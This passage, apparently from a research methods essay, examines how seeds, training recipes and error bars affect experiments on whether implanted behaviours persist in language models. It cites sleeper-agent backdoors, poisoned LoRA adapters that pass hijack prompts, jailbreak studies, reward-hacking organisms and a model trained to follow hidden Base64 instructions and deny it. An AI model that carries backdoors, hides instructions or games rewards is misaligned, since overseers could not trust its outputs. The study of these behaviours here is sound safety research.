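The factor 4.30 comes from the *t* distribution, which allows for how poorly three runs estimate the standard deviation. A removal of 167% is impossible, and so is a negative removal when the organism starts at 100%. The interval therefore includes every possible value. PPO's results on the metadata hack give a similar interval, from −17% to 168%.

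The small number of runs is part of the problem, but more runs would not make the average a good description of the results. If two thirds of runs remove about 80% of a behaviour and the rest remove nothing, a thousand runs will give a precise average of 53%. A developer who reads that figure may expect the method to remove about half of the behaviour, but a single run will remove either most of it or none. The paper reporting the comparison similarly calls its overall reinforcement-learning average of 13% "misleadingly low".

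The simplest remedy is to publish the persistence rate of every run, which takes little space when there are only three or five. Researchers can also report the share of runs in which the behaviour survived, using a threshold they fixed beforehand. At a threshold of 50%, the grader hack survived GRPO and the metadata hack survived PPO in one run of three each. These survival counts are the same, although the average persistence rates are 53% and 75% respectively.

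The threshold for survival should account for how often a model without any implanted objective chooses the cued answer anyway. The original Llama model did so on 25% of the grader-hack questions. After GRPO, the two successful runs had persistence rates of 18% and 23%, both below that level. A threshold of 10% is sensible for a phrase such as "I HATE YOU", which ordinary models never produce, but here it would count both runs as survivals even though there was probably nothing left to remove.

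A count also has its own uncertainty. If one of three runs shows survival, an exact 95% interval for the true survival rate runs from 0.8% to 91%. That interval contains only possible values, but it is still very wide, and a useful estimate takes many more runs. Researchers also should not force every result into two categories. The PPO run with seed 123 left a persistence rate of 68%, so describing the behaviour as either removed or unaffected would be wrong.

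In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) implanted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, then trained the model on a second backdoor to see whether this would displace the first. They sorted the results of 115 experiments into four categories. The second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of experiments, and in another 19% the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. The original survived partially in 10% and intact in 15%. An average of how often the original action occurred would not have revealed the cases where the old trigger set off the new action. The experiments varied the triggers, actions and training methods, so these percentages describe a mixture of recipes, not the spread among replicates of one recipe.

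For some purposes, the worst run matters more than the share of runs in which a behaviour survives. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested two safeguards meant to survive hostile fine-tuning. The original evaluation of one had disabled data shuffling and always chosen the most probable token, so repeating it would have given the same favourable result. Qi and colleagues enabled shuffling and ran the attack with five seeds, keeping the other settings unchanged. Changing the seed was enough to make the safeguard fail, and they found the same weakness in the other one. An attacker can try several seeds and keep the most successful run, so a safeguard that holds on average offers little protection.

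### Where seeds matter less

Some recipes vary much less across seeds than GRPO on a model organism. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the widest range of harmfulness scores after harmless fine-tuning was 0.73 to 0.82 over five seeds. If the results are roughly normal, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about four percentage points, less than a tenth of the figure for GRPO and the grader hack. Fine-tuning made the model more harmful in all four combinations of model and dataset.

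One run would therefore have been enough to find the main effect in that study, but not to settle smaller questions. The researchers also compared two sampling temperatures, and the ranges across the five seeds overlapped. With only one seed, they could have reached the opposite conclusion about temperature.

Removal by supervised fine-tuning also varied less than removal by reinforcement learning in the five-algorithm comparison. On Qwen3-4B, the persistence rate after supervised fine-tuning was 26 ± 7% for the metadata hack and 29 ± 14% for sycophancy, with three seeds each. The ± figures are probably standard deviations. If so, a spread of 14 points is too large to ignore when comparing two good methods, but it is small compared with the difference between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which removed at most 4% of any objective on the same model.

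A narrow spread across seeds for one backdoor method is weak evidence that another method's spread will be narrow. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) tested four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, with five seeds for each. The success rates of three of them varied by less than half a percentage point. The fourth ranged from 64% to nearly 100%, even though the dataset, network and share of poisoned images were the same.

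Some of these differences may depend on where a recipe falls relative to a tipping point. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to recognise prompts that try to hijack a language model, and implanted a backdoor that made the adapters pass such prompts as harmless when they began with a certain phrase. In a first series with one seed, the backdoor worked on at most 2% of prompts when the training data contained up to 10 poisoned examples and on all of them when it contained 25, which looked like a sudden jump. Lelle then trained three adapters at each count from 15 to 24.

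| Poisoned examples | Average success | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 9 points |
| 17 | 39% | 8 points |
| 20 | 73% | 17 points |
| 22 | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 92% | 2 points |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points |

The rise was more gradual than it had appeared in the first series, and results varied most between seeds in the middle of the rise. A standard deviation from three runs is very rough, so its peak at exactly 22 examples may be due to chance. Pooling the results gives more reliable estimates of about 16 points for counts from 18 to 22 examples and about 7 points for the other five counts.

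Runs should disagree less when their average outcome is near 0 or 1, because the average limits how much they can vary. For outcomes between 0 and 1 with an average of *m*, the standard deviation across all possible runs cannot exceed √(*m*(1 − *m*)). This limit is 50 percentage points when the average is 50%, but only about 22 when it is 95%.

Lelle attributes the variation in the middle to which examples became poisoned. That is plausible, but the same seed also set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data, so the experiment cannot separate these causes. It also measured only how well implanting worked. If removal has a similar threshold, seeds should matter most when the retraining is only just strong enough to remove the behaviour. Researchers looking for the smallest sufficient amount of retraining work in that range. The implanting threshold also moved when Lelle changed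 the model's size, so a safe retraining setting for one model may be borderline for another.

The spread between seeds can also grow gradually with more training. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated an unlearning experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four seeds. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few steps and then steadily widened. A short pilot run could therefore make the full run seem more reproducible than it is.

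### Randomness before implanting begins

Researchers met the same problem with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that others fine-tuned for particular tasks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trace the history in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. In 2020, McCoy and colleagues showed that models differing only in their training seed can generalise differently to unfamiliar kinds of data. The MultiBERTs project then released BERT models with different pretraining seeds, which researchers could fine-tune with several seeds each to compare the effects of the two stages. Changing the fine-tuning seed affected task predictions more than changing the pretraining seed, though measures of social bias shifted with the pretraining seed. PolyPythias (2025) extended the approach to models that generate text, with many pretraining runs on the same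 data. None of these projects included models trained to refuse harmful requests.

Chang and colleagues filled that gap with 150 models of 1 billion parameters. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, then gave the model from each run the same safety training with two different seeds. They tested the models on 3,212 jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and recorded how often each prompt succeeded. Across prompts, the success rates of models that shared a pretraining run correlated at 0.984. For models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was only 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779.

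Two models can be about equally easy to break and still have different weak points. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most effective against both models in 67% of pairs that differed in safety-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining run. The overall rate of successful attacks depended more on the data, which accounted for 49% of its variance, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed. When Chang and colleagues compared two sets of data using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23% of the time.

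Pretraining had the larger role here, the reverse of the earlier finding for BERT. The behaviours differ, and so does what the seed controls. In this experiment the safety-training seed changed only the order of the examples, while fine-tuning BERT for a task normally adds an output layer with random starting values. The result may also depend on the small size of the models.

Reusing a pretraining seed did not reproduce the model's weak points either. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order. After safety training, the correlation among models from these three runs was 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for models pretrained on that data with different seeds than to the 0.985 for models from a single run. Rounding differences in the hardware were apparently enough to make the pretraining runs diverge.

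Most persistence experiments begin with one released base model, so all the organisms and retraining runs share the same pretraining run. Five organisms made from Llama-3.2-3B can show how often a backdoor survives in that model, but not how the result would change if its developer had pretrained it again. Few laboratories could measure this at larger sizes. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, using about 15,000 processor-hours for each.

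## The view that training recipes matter more than seeds

Repeating a recipe with a new seed shows how much its result varies by chance, but not how the result would change with another optimizer, learning rate or backdoor. Researchers who hold a third view think these choices matter more than the seed to whether an implanted behaviour survives retraining, so they would use a limited number of runs to test many recipes, training each only once or twice. A new behaviour counts as a new recipe here because it needs different training data.

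Much of the support for this view comes from an attempt to repeat the sleeper-agent experiment. In that attempt, small changes to the training recipe seemed to change the outcome.

### Five sleeper agents and two ways to retrain them

Several researchers tried to build their own sleeper agents after 2024 and found the backdoors easy to remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites cases in which model organisms forgot the backdoor after training that did not target it. Those organisms were smaller than the 2024 originals and had seen fewer examples to implant the backdoor, so either difference could explain the result. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) describes the Llama rebuild, which copied the original setup as closely as possible with open models.

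The researchers built five organisms by training all the weights of Llama-3.3-70B or Llama-3.1-8B. Before retraining, every organism wrote "I HATE YOU" on every triggered prompt. The researchers varied both the base model and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Four organisms used Adam, the standard choice. The fifth used SOAP, a newer optimizer that applies Adam's rule in a rotated coordinate system and updates the rotation during training.

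They also varied whether they used chain-of-thought distillation. In the distilled version, a Llama model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing each ordinary answer, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training on the answer. In the other version, the Llama model answered directly. The triggered examples in both versions repeated "I HATE YOU" between 30 and 100 times, so distillation changed only the examples of normal behaviour.

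For retraining, the researchers paired prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, with answers from a Qwen model. Qwen answered normally in one condition and was told to talk like a pirate in the other. Neither condition included the trigger.

| Base model | Distillation | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
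| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

"Survived" means the researchers could not remove the backdoor without substantially harming the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They tried especially hard with the last organism, retraining all its weights as well as an adapter. The strongest pirate training lowered its persistence rate to about 50%, but its mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

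Some of these results contradict the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, which found that distillation made backdoors more persistent. Here, backdoors were harder to remove from the undistilled models at both sizes. The researchers also saw weak signs that the backdoor was more persistent in the smaller model.

The recipes also differed in training length, which is not in the table. At 70 billion parameters, the undistilled organism trained on a third more output tokens than the distilled Adam organism. The researchers found that longer implanting generally made the 70B backdoors more persistent, so the extra training might explain the difference at this size. It cannot explain the difference at 8 billion parameters, where the undistilled organism was again more persistent despite having trained on less than a third as many tokens.

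The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the new style carries over to triggered prompts, where it replaces "I HATE YOU". But when they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. "Removed" therefore means that the model no longer showed the behaviour at the end of retraining, though the backdoor may still have been there, suppressed. They don't dispute the 2024 results, but they predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too.

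### How hard to retrain and when to test

In pirate training on the 70B organisms, the backdoor disappeared in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers thought that some organisms might never lose the backdoor at that rate. The difference would have been only threefold if the number of steps needed were inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. An experiment that stopped after 100 steps would have found that the backdoor survived only at the lower rate.

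Separate experiments on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern with other behaviours. In one, the researchers prompted the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats if it was 1. They retrained it only on prompts with the flag at 0, and counted the steps until it mentioned elephants 50% of the time when the flag was 1. Across several such tasks, they continued the low-rate training until learning rate times steps was 4 to 56 times what had been enough at the high rate. Some of these runs still had not reached the 50% mark.

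The researchers also measured chance variation by running some of the tasks ten times with the examples in a different order. The number of steps needed varied considerably, and they used error bars of a factor of four, slightly more than the spread in the most variable task. By that standard, data order could explain the smallest learning-rate effects but not a factor of 56. Few persistence experiments have compared the effect of a recipe choice with run-to-run variation so directly.

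The researchers found that high learning rates can also damage a model's performance on several tasks, though brief training on around 40 good answers often restored most of the lost ability. They advise trying learning rates about ten times the usual before concluding that a behaviour resists retraining.

The length of retraining matters in a less predictable way. In the Llama rebuild, the backdoor sometimes faded early in retraining and then came back as it continued, which the researchers call "backdoor return". To see how common this was, they took copies of each of the three 70B organisms from six points during implanting and retrained each copy on ordinary answers. The backdoor returned in several of these 18 runs. The training loss jumped during some returns but not others, and returns also occurred at lower learning rates. Returns were much less common with pirate training. The researchers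 cannot explain the returns or predict which runs will show one.

Suppose a backdoor's persistence rate falls from 100% to 5% after 50 steps of retraining, then climbs to 70% by step 200. With a survival threshold of 10%, the backdoor counts as removed at step 50 but as surviving at step 200. If a replicate followed the same curve with a 50-step delay, a test at step 50 would give opposite results for the two runs, although they differ only in timing. Timing differences like this could explain some of the disagreement between seeds in other studies. Researchers can fix the test step in advance or publish the whole curve, but choosing the lowest point after seeing the results would make the retraining look more effective than it is.

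### Fifteen backdoors instead of one

The rebuild varied the recipe but used a single backdoor. In May 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a follow-up with 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the new organisms repeated "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU" when the trigger appeared. Others worked insults into their answers, mentioned cats or the Golden Gate Bridge, refused to help, or switched to Spanish. The rebuild and the follow-up were not fully independent, since Stastny co-wrote both.

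The researchers replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how much mathematics ability the model lost when retraining removed the backdoor. If a developer used the intact organism for half of all prompts and a completely broken model for the rest, the persistence rate and the mathematics score would both halve. Useful retraining has to reduce the persistence rate by a larger proportion than the mathematics score. The researchers plotted the share of mathematics ability that remained against the persistence rate and calculated the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that retraining does no better than breaking the model, while an area near 1 means that it removes the backdoor with almost no loss of mathematics ability.

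Backdoors implanted by training all the weights were clearly harder to remove than those implanted with LoRA adapters, but the difference shrank as the adapter's rank increased. That makes sense, because a higher-rank adapter is closer to full-weight training. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an adapter of rank 2,048 trains 2 × 4,096 × 2,048 numbers, exactly as many as the matrix contains. The more robust organisms still lost some of their behaviour. On average, pirate training cut the persistence rate by about a quarter before the mathematics score had fallen by 10%.

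The researchers averaged the curves over the 15 backdoors and calculated confidence intervals from the differences among them. Readers can use these intervals to judge whether full-weight training would also give more persistent results with other backdoors of this kind, which they could not do with intervals from 15 seeds of one backdoor.

The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the 15 backdoors are like a random sample. The researchers chose the backdoors themselves, and they point out that these are not a random sample. Some are also very similar. Six involve telling the user that the model hates or loves them, three are refusals and two are about cats. Grouped by type, the 15 make up perhaps seven different behaviours. If backdoors within a group always gave the same result, and the groups were of equal size, the standard error would be about 1.5 times (√(15/7)) what the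 formula gives.

The researchers suggest that a paired *t*-test might suit the comparison better. It takes the difference between the full-weight organism and the LoRA organism for each backdoor, then checks whether the average difference could plausibly be zero. Some backdoors are easier to remove than others under either method, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison.

The follow-up also tested whether several findings from the rebuild held for more than one backdoor.

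| Finding with "I HATE YOU" in the Llama rebuild | Result in the follow-up |
|---|---|
| Pirate-style answers work better than ordinary ones | Same result |
| Distillation makes the backdoor easier to remove | Same result |
| Implanting with SOAP makes the backdoor harder to remove | No general effect |
| Longer implanting makes the backdoor harder to remove | No effect beyond a certain point |

The evidence for SOAP had come from one pair of 70B organisms, one trained with Adam and the other with SOAP. Ordinary retraining mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam organism and left it intact in the SOAP organism. If the optimizer made no difference and each organism had an even chance of keeping its backdoor, this result would occur one time in four. A few more organisms with each optimizer would have shown whether the difference was repeatable.

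Ten seeds could have established that SOAP protects "I HATE YOU" in Llama-3.3-70B, and a reader might reasonably have started using SOAP to make other model organisms more robust. Trying other backdoors showed that SOAP does not make model organisms more robust in general, which more seeds of the original recipe could not have shown.

The follow-up does not show why the original finding failed to replicate. The finding may have been chance, or SOAP may have a real effect in that one organism's recipe. The researchers had changed the backdoor, the model size and the measure of persistence. The new measure mattered because retraining did much less damage to the mathematics ability of SOAP organisms. Their backdoors can therefore be removed with less loss of ability, so these organisms look less robust under a measure that counts that loss. The researchers do not know why SOAP protects ability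 in this way.

### Errors that every replicate shares

Running more seeds reduces the error that comes from chance, but it does not correct a flaw in the recipe, because every replicate has the same flaw.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found such a flaw in their own data. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice until it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, then retrained it on safe advice, and then trained it on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to be enough to repair the model and give it lasting protection, since it stayed well behaved during the second round of risky advice.

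Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the protection disappeared, and they could make the model misbehave again after repairing it. They saw similar trends with medical advice. Running twenty seeds on the original data would have given a precise estimate of an effect that depended largely on answer length. They used one base model and report no replicate seeds, so the size of the change after they matched the lengths is uncertain.

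A comparison recipe exposed a similar problem in an experiment on honesty training. Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B to follow hidden instructions written in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, and to deny doing so. Honesty training raised how often the model confessed from under 1% to 59%, but how often it followed the hidden instructions fell from 81% to 8%, and most of its confessions were to things it had not done. Fine-tuning on 500 ordinary Alpaca examples also reduced how often it followed them to about 8%, so the loss of the behaviour had little to do with honesty. Researchers would not have discovered this by replicating the honesty training alone.

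The type of behaviour may matter as well. The same researchers also tried Alpaca fine-tuning on an existing organism trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal. The belief rate fell from 77% to 29%, a smaller drop than for the Base64 behaviour. The organism also had a different base model, which could account for some of the difference.

Few studies have directly compared the effects of seeds and recipes. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Model Organism Lottery*, but they measured how easily interpretability tools could discover an implanted behaviour, not whether it survived retraining. They built 61 organisms from two models of about 1 billion parameters, using seven training methods. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and they adjusted the training so that organisms with the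 same quirk showed it about equally often.

The tools' success still depended heavily on the training method. For one quirk, a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, Szablewski and colleagues also trained the organisms with three data orders. The order usually made little difference, and even when it mattered, results varied much less between orders than between training methods. This supports the view that recipes matter more than seeds, but the tools generally did poorly on the cake quirk, and scores near the bottom of the scale have little room to vary between seeds.

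The best and worst methods varied by quirk, and the ranking sometimes changed with the base model. A team that replicated all seven methods many times, but only on the Italian-food quirk, would have obtained a reliable ranking for that quirk, but not one that applied elsewhere.

### What one run per recipe can support

The recipe effects may not exist. If researchers train each recipe only once, any difference between two recipes' results could come from the seeds instead. In the Llama rebuild, ordinary retraining mostly removed the backdoor from one organism out of five. If all five recipes had the same 20% chance of removal, exactly one removal would be the most likely result, with a probability of 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%. That column of the table therefore gives no reason on its own to think that distillation, optimizer or base model matters.

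The advantage of pirate training has somewhat better support. The two retraining methods had different results for three organisms, and pirate training did better each time. If neither method were better, all three differences would favour the same method one time in four. This is weak evidence by itself, but the follow-up found the same advantage across 15 backdoors.

The 8B organism that kept its backdoor did so through several kinds of retraining, so one unlucky retraining run cannot explain the result. But the researchers built only one organism with that recipe, and another seed might have produced a weaker backdoor.

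Defenders of varied recipes reply that researchers can average away seed noise without repeating any single recipe. Each backdoor comes with its own seed noise, and if those errors are independent, they tend to cancel in the average. Suppose that researchers compare two ways of implanting *J* backdoors, with *R* runs of each method per backdoor. Let σ be the run-to-run standard deviation, and let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect from one backdoor to another. The average difference then has a standard error of

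√(τ²/*J* + 2σ²/(*JR*)).

Each method gets *JR* runs. If that total is fixed, the second term stays the same however researchers divide the runs, but the first term shrinks as they add backdoors. The best plan for estimating the average effect is therefore to run each backdoor once.

The table shows what this means for 15 runs per method, with σ and τ both set to an illustrative 20 percentage points.

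| Design | Standard error for the average over all such backdoors | Standard error for one particular backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 backdoors, 1 run each | 9 points | 28 points |
| 5 backdoors, 3 runs each | 12 points | 16 points |
| 1 backdoor, 15 runs | 21 points | 7 points |

The two purposes call for opposite designs. With only one backdoor, the researchers could not calculate the 21 points from their data, because the data would not show how the effect varies between backdoors. With 15 backdoors, the spread of the differences already includes the seed noise, so an ordinary confidence interval accounts for both seed noise and variation between backdoors.

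A simple check requires no estimate of σ or τ. If two methods are equally good, each is equally likely to do better on any given backdoor, and the chance that one of them does better on at least 12 of 15 backdoors is 3.5%.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, used this kind of design on a larger scale. They took 80 released organisms, each of which other researchers had given a hidden decision rule by supervised fine-tuning, and retrained the same base model on each rule with direct preference optimization. The original organisms averaged 86% of the base model's chat-quality score, and the new ones scored significantly higher. With so many rules, an unusual run or two would hardly affect this comparison of the two training methods, though the average is much weaker evidence about any one of the 80 organisms.

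Averaging cannot remove errors that all the organisms share. The follow-up's 15 backdoors were all in the same released Llama model, so they can't be used to tell how another pretraining run would have behaved. Averaging also requires many recipes, but the rebuild used only one pair of organisms to compare optimizers and two pairs to compare distillation.

A developer with a fixed training procedure needs to know how often it fails, which requires replicates of the same recipe. The reinforcement-learning recipe, for example, removed about 80% of a behaviour with two seeds and none of it with the third. General advice on how to build robust model organisms is a claim about a population of recipes, so 15 runs provide better evidence for it if each uses a different backdoor than if they all use the same one.

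Claims about exceptions need both kinds of variation. In the follow-up, some backdoors resisted removal even when implanted with adapters, while others were fragile even after full-weight training. Each observation comes from a single implanting run. Testing whether the behaviour itself makes a backdoor unusually persistent would require building several model organisms with that backdoor and several with an ordinary one.

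Some studies have enough compute to vary both the training recipe and the seed from the start. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* used 18 adapter ranks with three seeds each, for a total of 54 fine-tuning runs on a 32-billion-parameter model. It examined how misbehaviour arises, but the same design would work for testing whether misbehaviour persists through retraining. Researchers could measure how much results vary between seeds at each rank and check whether a pattern holds at more than one rank.

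## What an error bar on persistence should cover

An error bar describes how much a result would change if somebody repeated part of the experiment. In a persistence study, that part could be the choice of test prompts, the retraining, the implanting, or the choice of backdoor and base model. Each gives a different interval around the same average.

The checklist attached to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) calls for papers to state which sources of variation their error bars capture and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The latter distinction matters a great deal with few runs. GRPO removed 82%, 77% and 0% of the grader hack in its three Llama runs. A paper could correctly report the average as 53 ± 38, 53 ± 46, 53 ± 27 or 53 ± 114. The first two error figures are standard deviations, which describe the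 spread of single runs. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs gives 38, and dividing by one less gives 46. The standard error of the average is 27, and 114 is the distance from the average to either end of its 95% confidence interval. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses the formula that gives the smaller standard deviation, but says so and reports the number of seeds, so readers can convert the figures.

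Some graphs show the full range instead. The error bands in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* run from the lowest to the highest of five results. A sixth run of the same recipe is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth, so it has only a two-in-three chance of falling inside the band. With three seeds, the next run would have a one-in-two chance.

A developer about to train one model needs an interval for that run, which is much wider than the interval for the average across runs. If five runs have a standard deviation of 10 points and the results are roughly normal, the 95% interval extends about 12 points either way for the average and about 30 for the next run.

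"Three seeds" can mean different things. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the seeds changed the data order and the sample of training examples. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, they changed the adapter's starting values, the data order and dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the network during training), but not the training examples. Only the first paper's error bars therefore include variation from the sample of training data.

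### Three layers of chance

Consider a study that builds *a* organisms with one recipe, retrains each of them *b* times and tests every retrained model on *m* prompts. If all the draws are independent, the average persistence rate has a variance of

σ_O²/*a* + σ_R²/(*ab*) + σ_P²/(*abm*).

Here σ_O is the standard deviation between organisms, σ_R between retraining runs of one organism, and σ_P between one model's answers to different prompts. The standard error is the square root of the whole sum.

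The table uses 500 prompts and illustrative values of 20 points for σ_O, 15 for σ_R and 30 for σ_P. A model that shows the behaviour on 90% of prompts has a σ_P of 30 points, because √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3.

| Organisms | Retraining runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 points |
| 1 | 3 | 22 points |
| 1 | 100 | 20 points |
| 3 | 1 | 14 points |
| 3 | 3 | 13 points |
| 10 | 1 | 8 points |

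Three retraining runs of one organism barely improve on a single run, because the between-organism variance, σ_O², is still divided by one. Even a hundred runs would leave a standard error of 20 points. Three runs spread over three organisms give a standard error of 14 points. Adding prompts would barely reduce it further, since the prompt term contributes less than one squared point to that design's total variance of 209.

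Researchers who retrain one organism three times will also underestimate their uncertainty about the recipe. The spread they see comes only from retraining and testing, so they will calculate a standard error of about 9 points. That is reasonable for this organism's average response to retraining, but the error bar for the recipe should be more than twice as long.

Whether to build more organisms or retrain the existing ones also depends on how long each takes. If an organism takes time *c*_O to build and *c*_R to retrain, the most efficient number of retraining runs per organism is about (σ_R/σ_O) × √(*c*_O/*c*_R). With the values above, this gives three retraining runs for an organism that takes 16 times as long to build as to retrain. Many organisms are much quicker to build than that. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, implanting a behaviour in an 8-billion-parameter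 Llama took about 20 minutes, while retraining, including data preparation, took 50 to 110 minutes. With those times, it is most efficient to start every retraining run from a new organism.

### How little a thousand prompts can add

Pseudoreplication means using only the prompt term of this formula. Survey statisticians measure the resulting error with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the idea on mathematics problems built from templates. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51%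 of the time.

In a persistence study, the source is the trained model. In the example with three separately built organisms, ρ is (20² + 15²)/(20² + 15² + 30²), or 0.41, and the design effect is about 205. The 1,500 answers therefore provide as much information about the recipe as seven answers from seven different models would.

A common remedy is the clustered standard error, which accounts for correlations within each group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. That is about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. In persistence experiments, researchers would group the answers by run, or by organism if several runs share one.

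The layered formula needs another term when every run uses the same prompts, as most do. Some prompts bring out the behaviour in nearly every model, and adding runs does not average out their effect. If σ_Q is the standard deviation between prompts in their average effect across models, the extra term is σ_Q²/*m*, and σ_P then covers only the remaining variation. *HALDETECT* found such overlap between runs when it compared the errors of three seeds at each of three data sizes. All nine models failed on the same 18 of 1,000 test items. Yet two seeds with identical error scores disagreed on 17 items, so some errors depended on the seed.

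The extra term adds little with 500 varied prompts but matters more when the test is short. The consistency-training researchers used 24 tasks to measure reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how answers are scored. Before retraining, the organisms reward hacked 76% of the time. If tasks differed as much as that average allows, the choice of tasks would contribute a standard error of about 9 percentage points (0.43/√24), however many organisms the researchers built. Much of this error cancels when they compare each model before and after retraining on the same tasks.

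Runs can also share a judge model, and adding more seeds will not reveal that model's mistakes. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. Arawjo suggests correcting the scores by estimating the judge's bias from a smaller set of answers scored by people.

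Testing at a temperature of zero removes the randomness in a model's answers, but Miller advises against doing this just to get a shorter error bar, because it changes what the test measures. Suppose a retrained model begins its answer with "I HATE YOU" 40% of the time, and the other 60% of the time gives an ordinary answer that always starts with the same word. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the more likely first word, so its persistence rate drops from 40% in normal use to 0%.

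### Twenty-five runs on five base models

The consistency-training study, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows how much the choice of layer can matter. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers across related prompts or repeated samples, usually by training it on its own outputs. To test whether this weakens or strengthens existing unwanted behaviour, the researchers applied seven methods to 108 organisms with four behaviours: reward hacking, sycophancy, emergent misalignment and a spurious correlation that made models rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned ambiance. They report 602 runs, but their tables of significance tests add up to 682, apparently because the 602 includes only half of the runs for two of the methods.

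Five of the methods train on answers the model has generated. For models of up to 20 billion parameters, the standard deviation is larger than the average change in all 20 combinations of these methods and the behaviours. The biggest effect came from Diverse-Decoding, which generates answers in three ways and trains on the one that a separate model ranks highest. It reduced reward hacking by an average of 27.7 points, with a standard deviation of 28.6.

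That spread is over 25 runs, five seeds on each of five base models, and seeds probably account for little of it. The average reduction was 61.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 44.7 for Mistral-7B and 36.7 for the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama. The overall average was 27.7, so the other two models, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B, must together have averaged an increase of about 2 points. If the per-model figures are averages over the five seeds, differences between base models account for at least 80% of the variance.

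The same 25 runs can therefore support very different error bars. The intervals below are approximate because they are reconstructed from the published averages.

| How the analysis treats the runs | 95% interval for the average change |
|---|---|
| New seeds, same five base models | −33 to −22 points |
| 25 independent runs | −40 to −16 points |
| New base models as well as new seeds | −63 to +8 points |

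The narrowest interval is appropriate for a claim about these five models. A claim that Diverse-Decoding reduces reward hacking in all kinds of language models requires the widest interval, which includes zero. Even the widest interval may be too narrow, because two of the five models are versions of the same Llama and share its pretraining. The middle interval has no clear interpretation, because runs on the same base model are not independent.

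### Counting the runs that improved

Because the results varied so much, the researchers used the share of runs in which the unwanted behaviour decreased as their main measure. With Diverse-Decoding, reward hacking decreased in 20 of the 25 runs. They assessed such counts with a binomial test, which gives the probability of a result at least this uneven if every run were equally likely to go up or down. For 20 of 25, that probability is 0.4%. The published figure is 1.9% because it includes two single-seed runs at 70 billion parameters, and reward hacking increased in both. Neither value meets the study's threshold of 0.18%, which is adjusted for 28 such tests. Six of the 28 tests did meet it.

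Counting directions prevents one extreme run from dominating the result. The test also requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it still works when results are bimodal.

However, the count leaves out the size of the change. Another method, Multi-View Consistency, reduced emergent misalignment in 74% of runs, almost as large a share as Diverse-Decoding achieved for reward hacking, but the average reduction was only 1.4 points. When changes are that small, noise in the test can determine whether a run counts as an improvement. The count also doesn't show whether the behaviour survived. An organism that hacked its reward 76% of the time before retraining and 70% afterwards counts as improved, and so does one that stopped completely.

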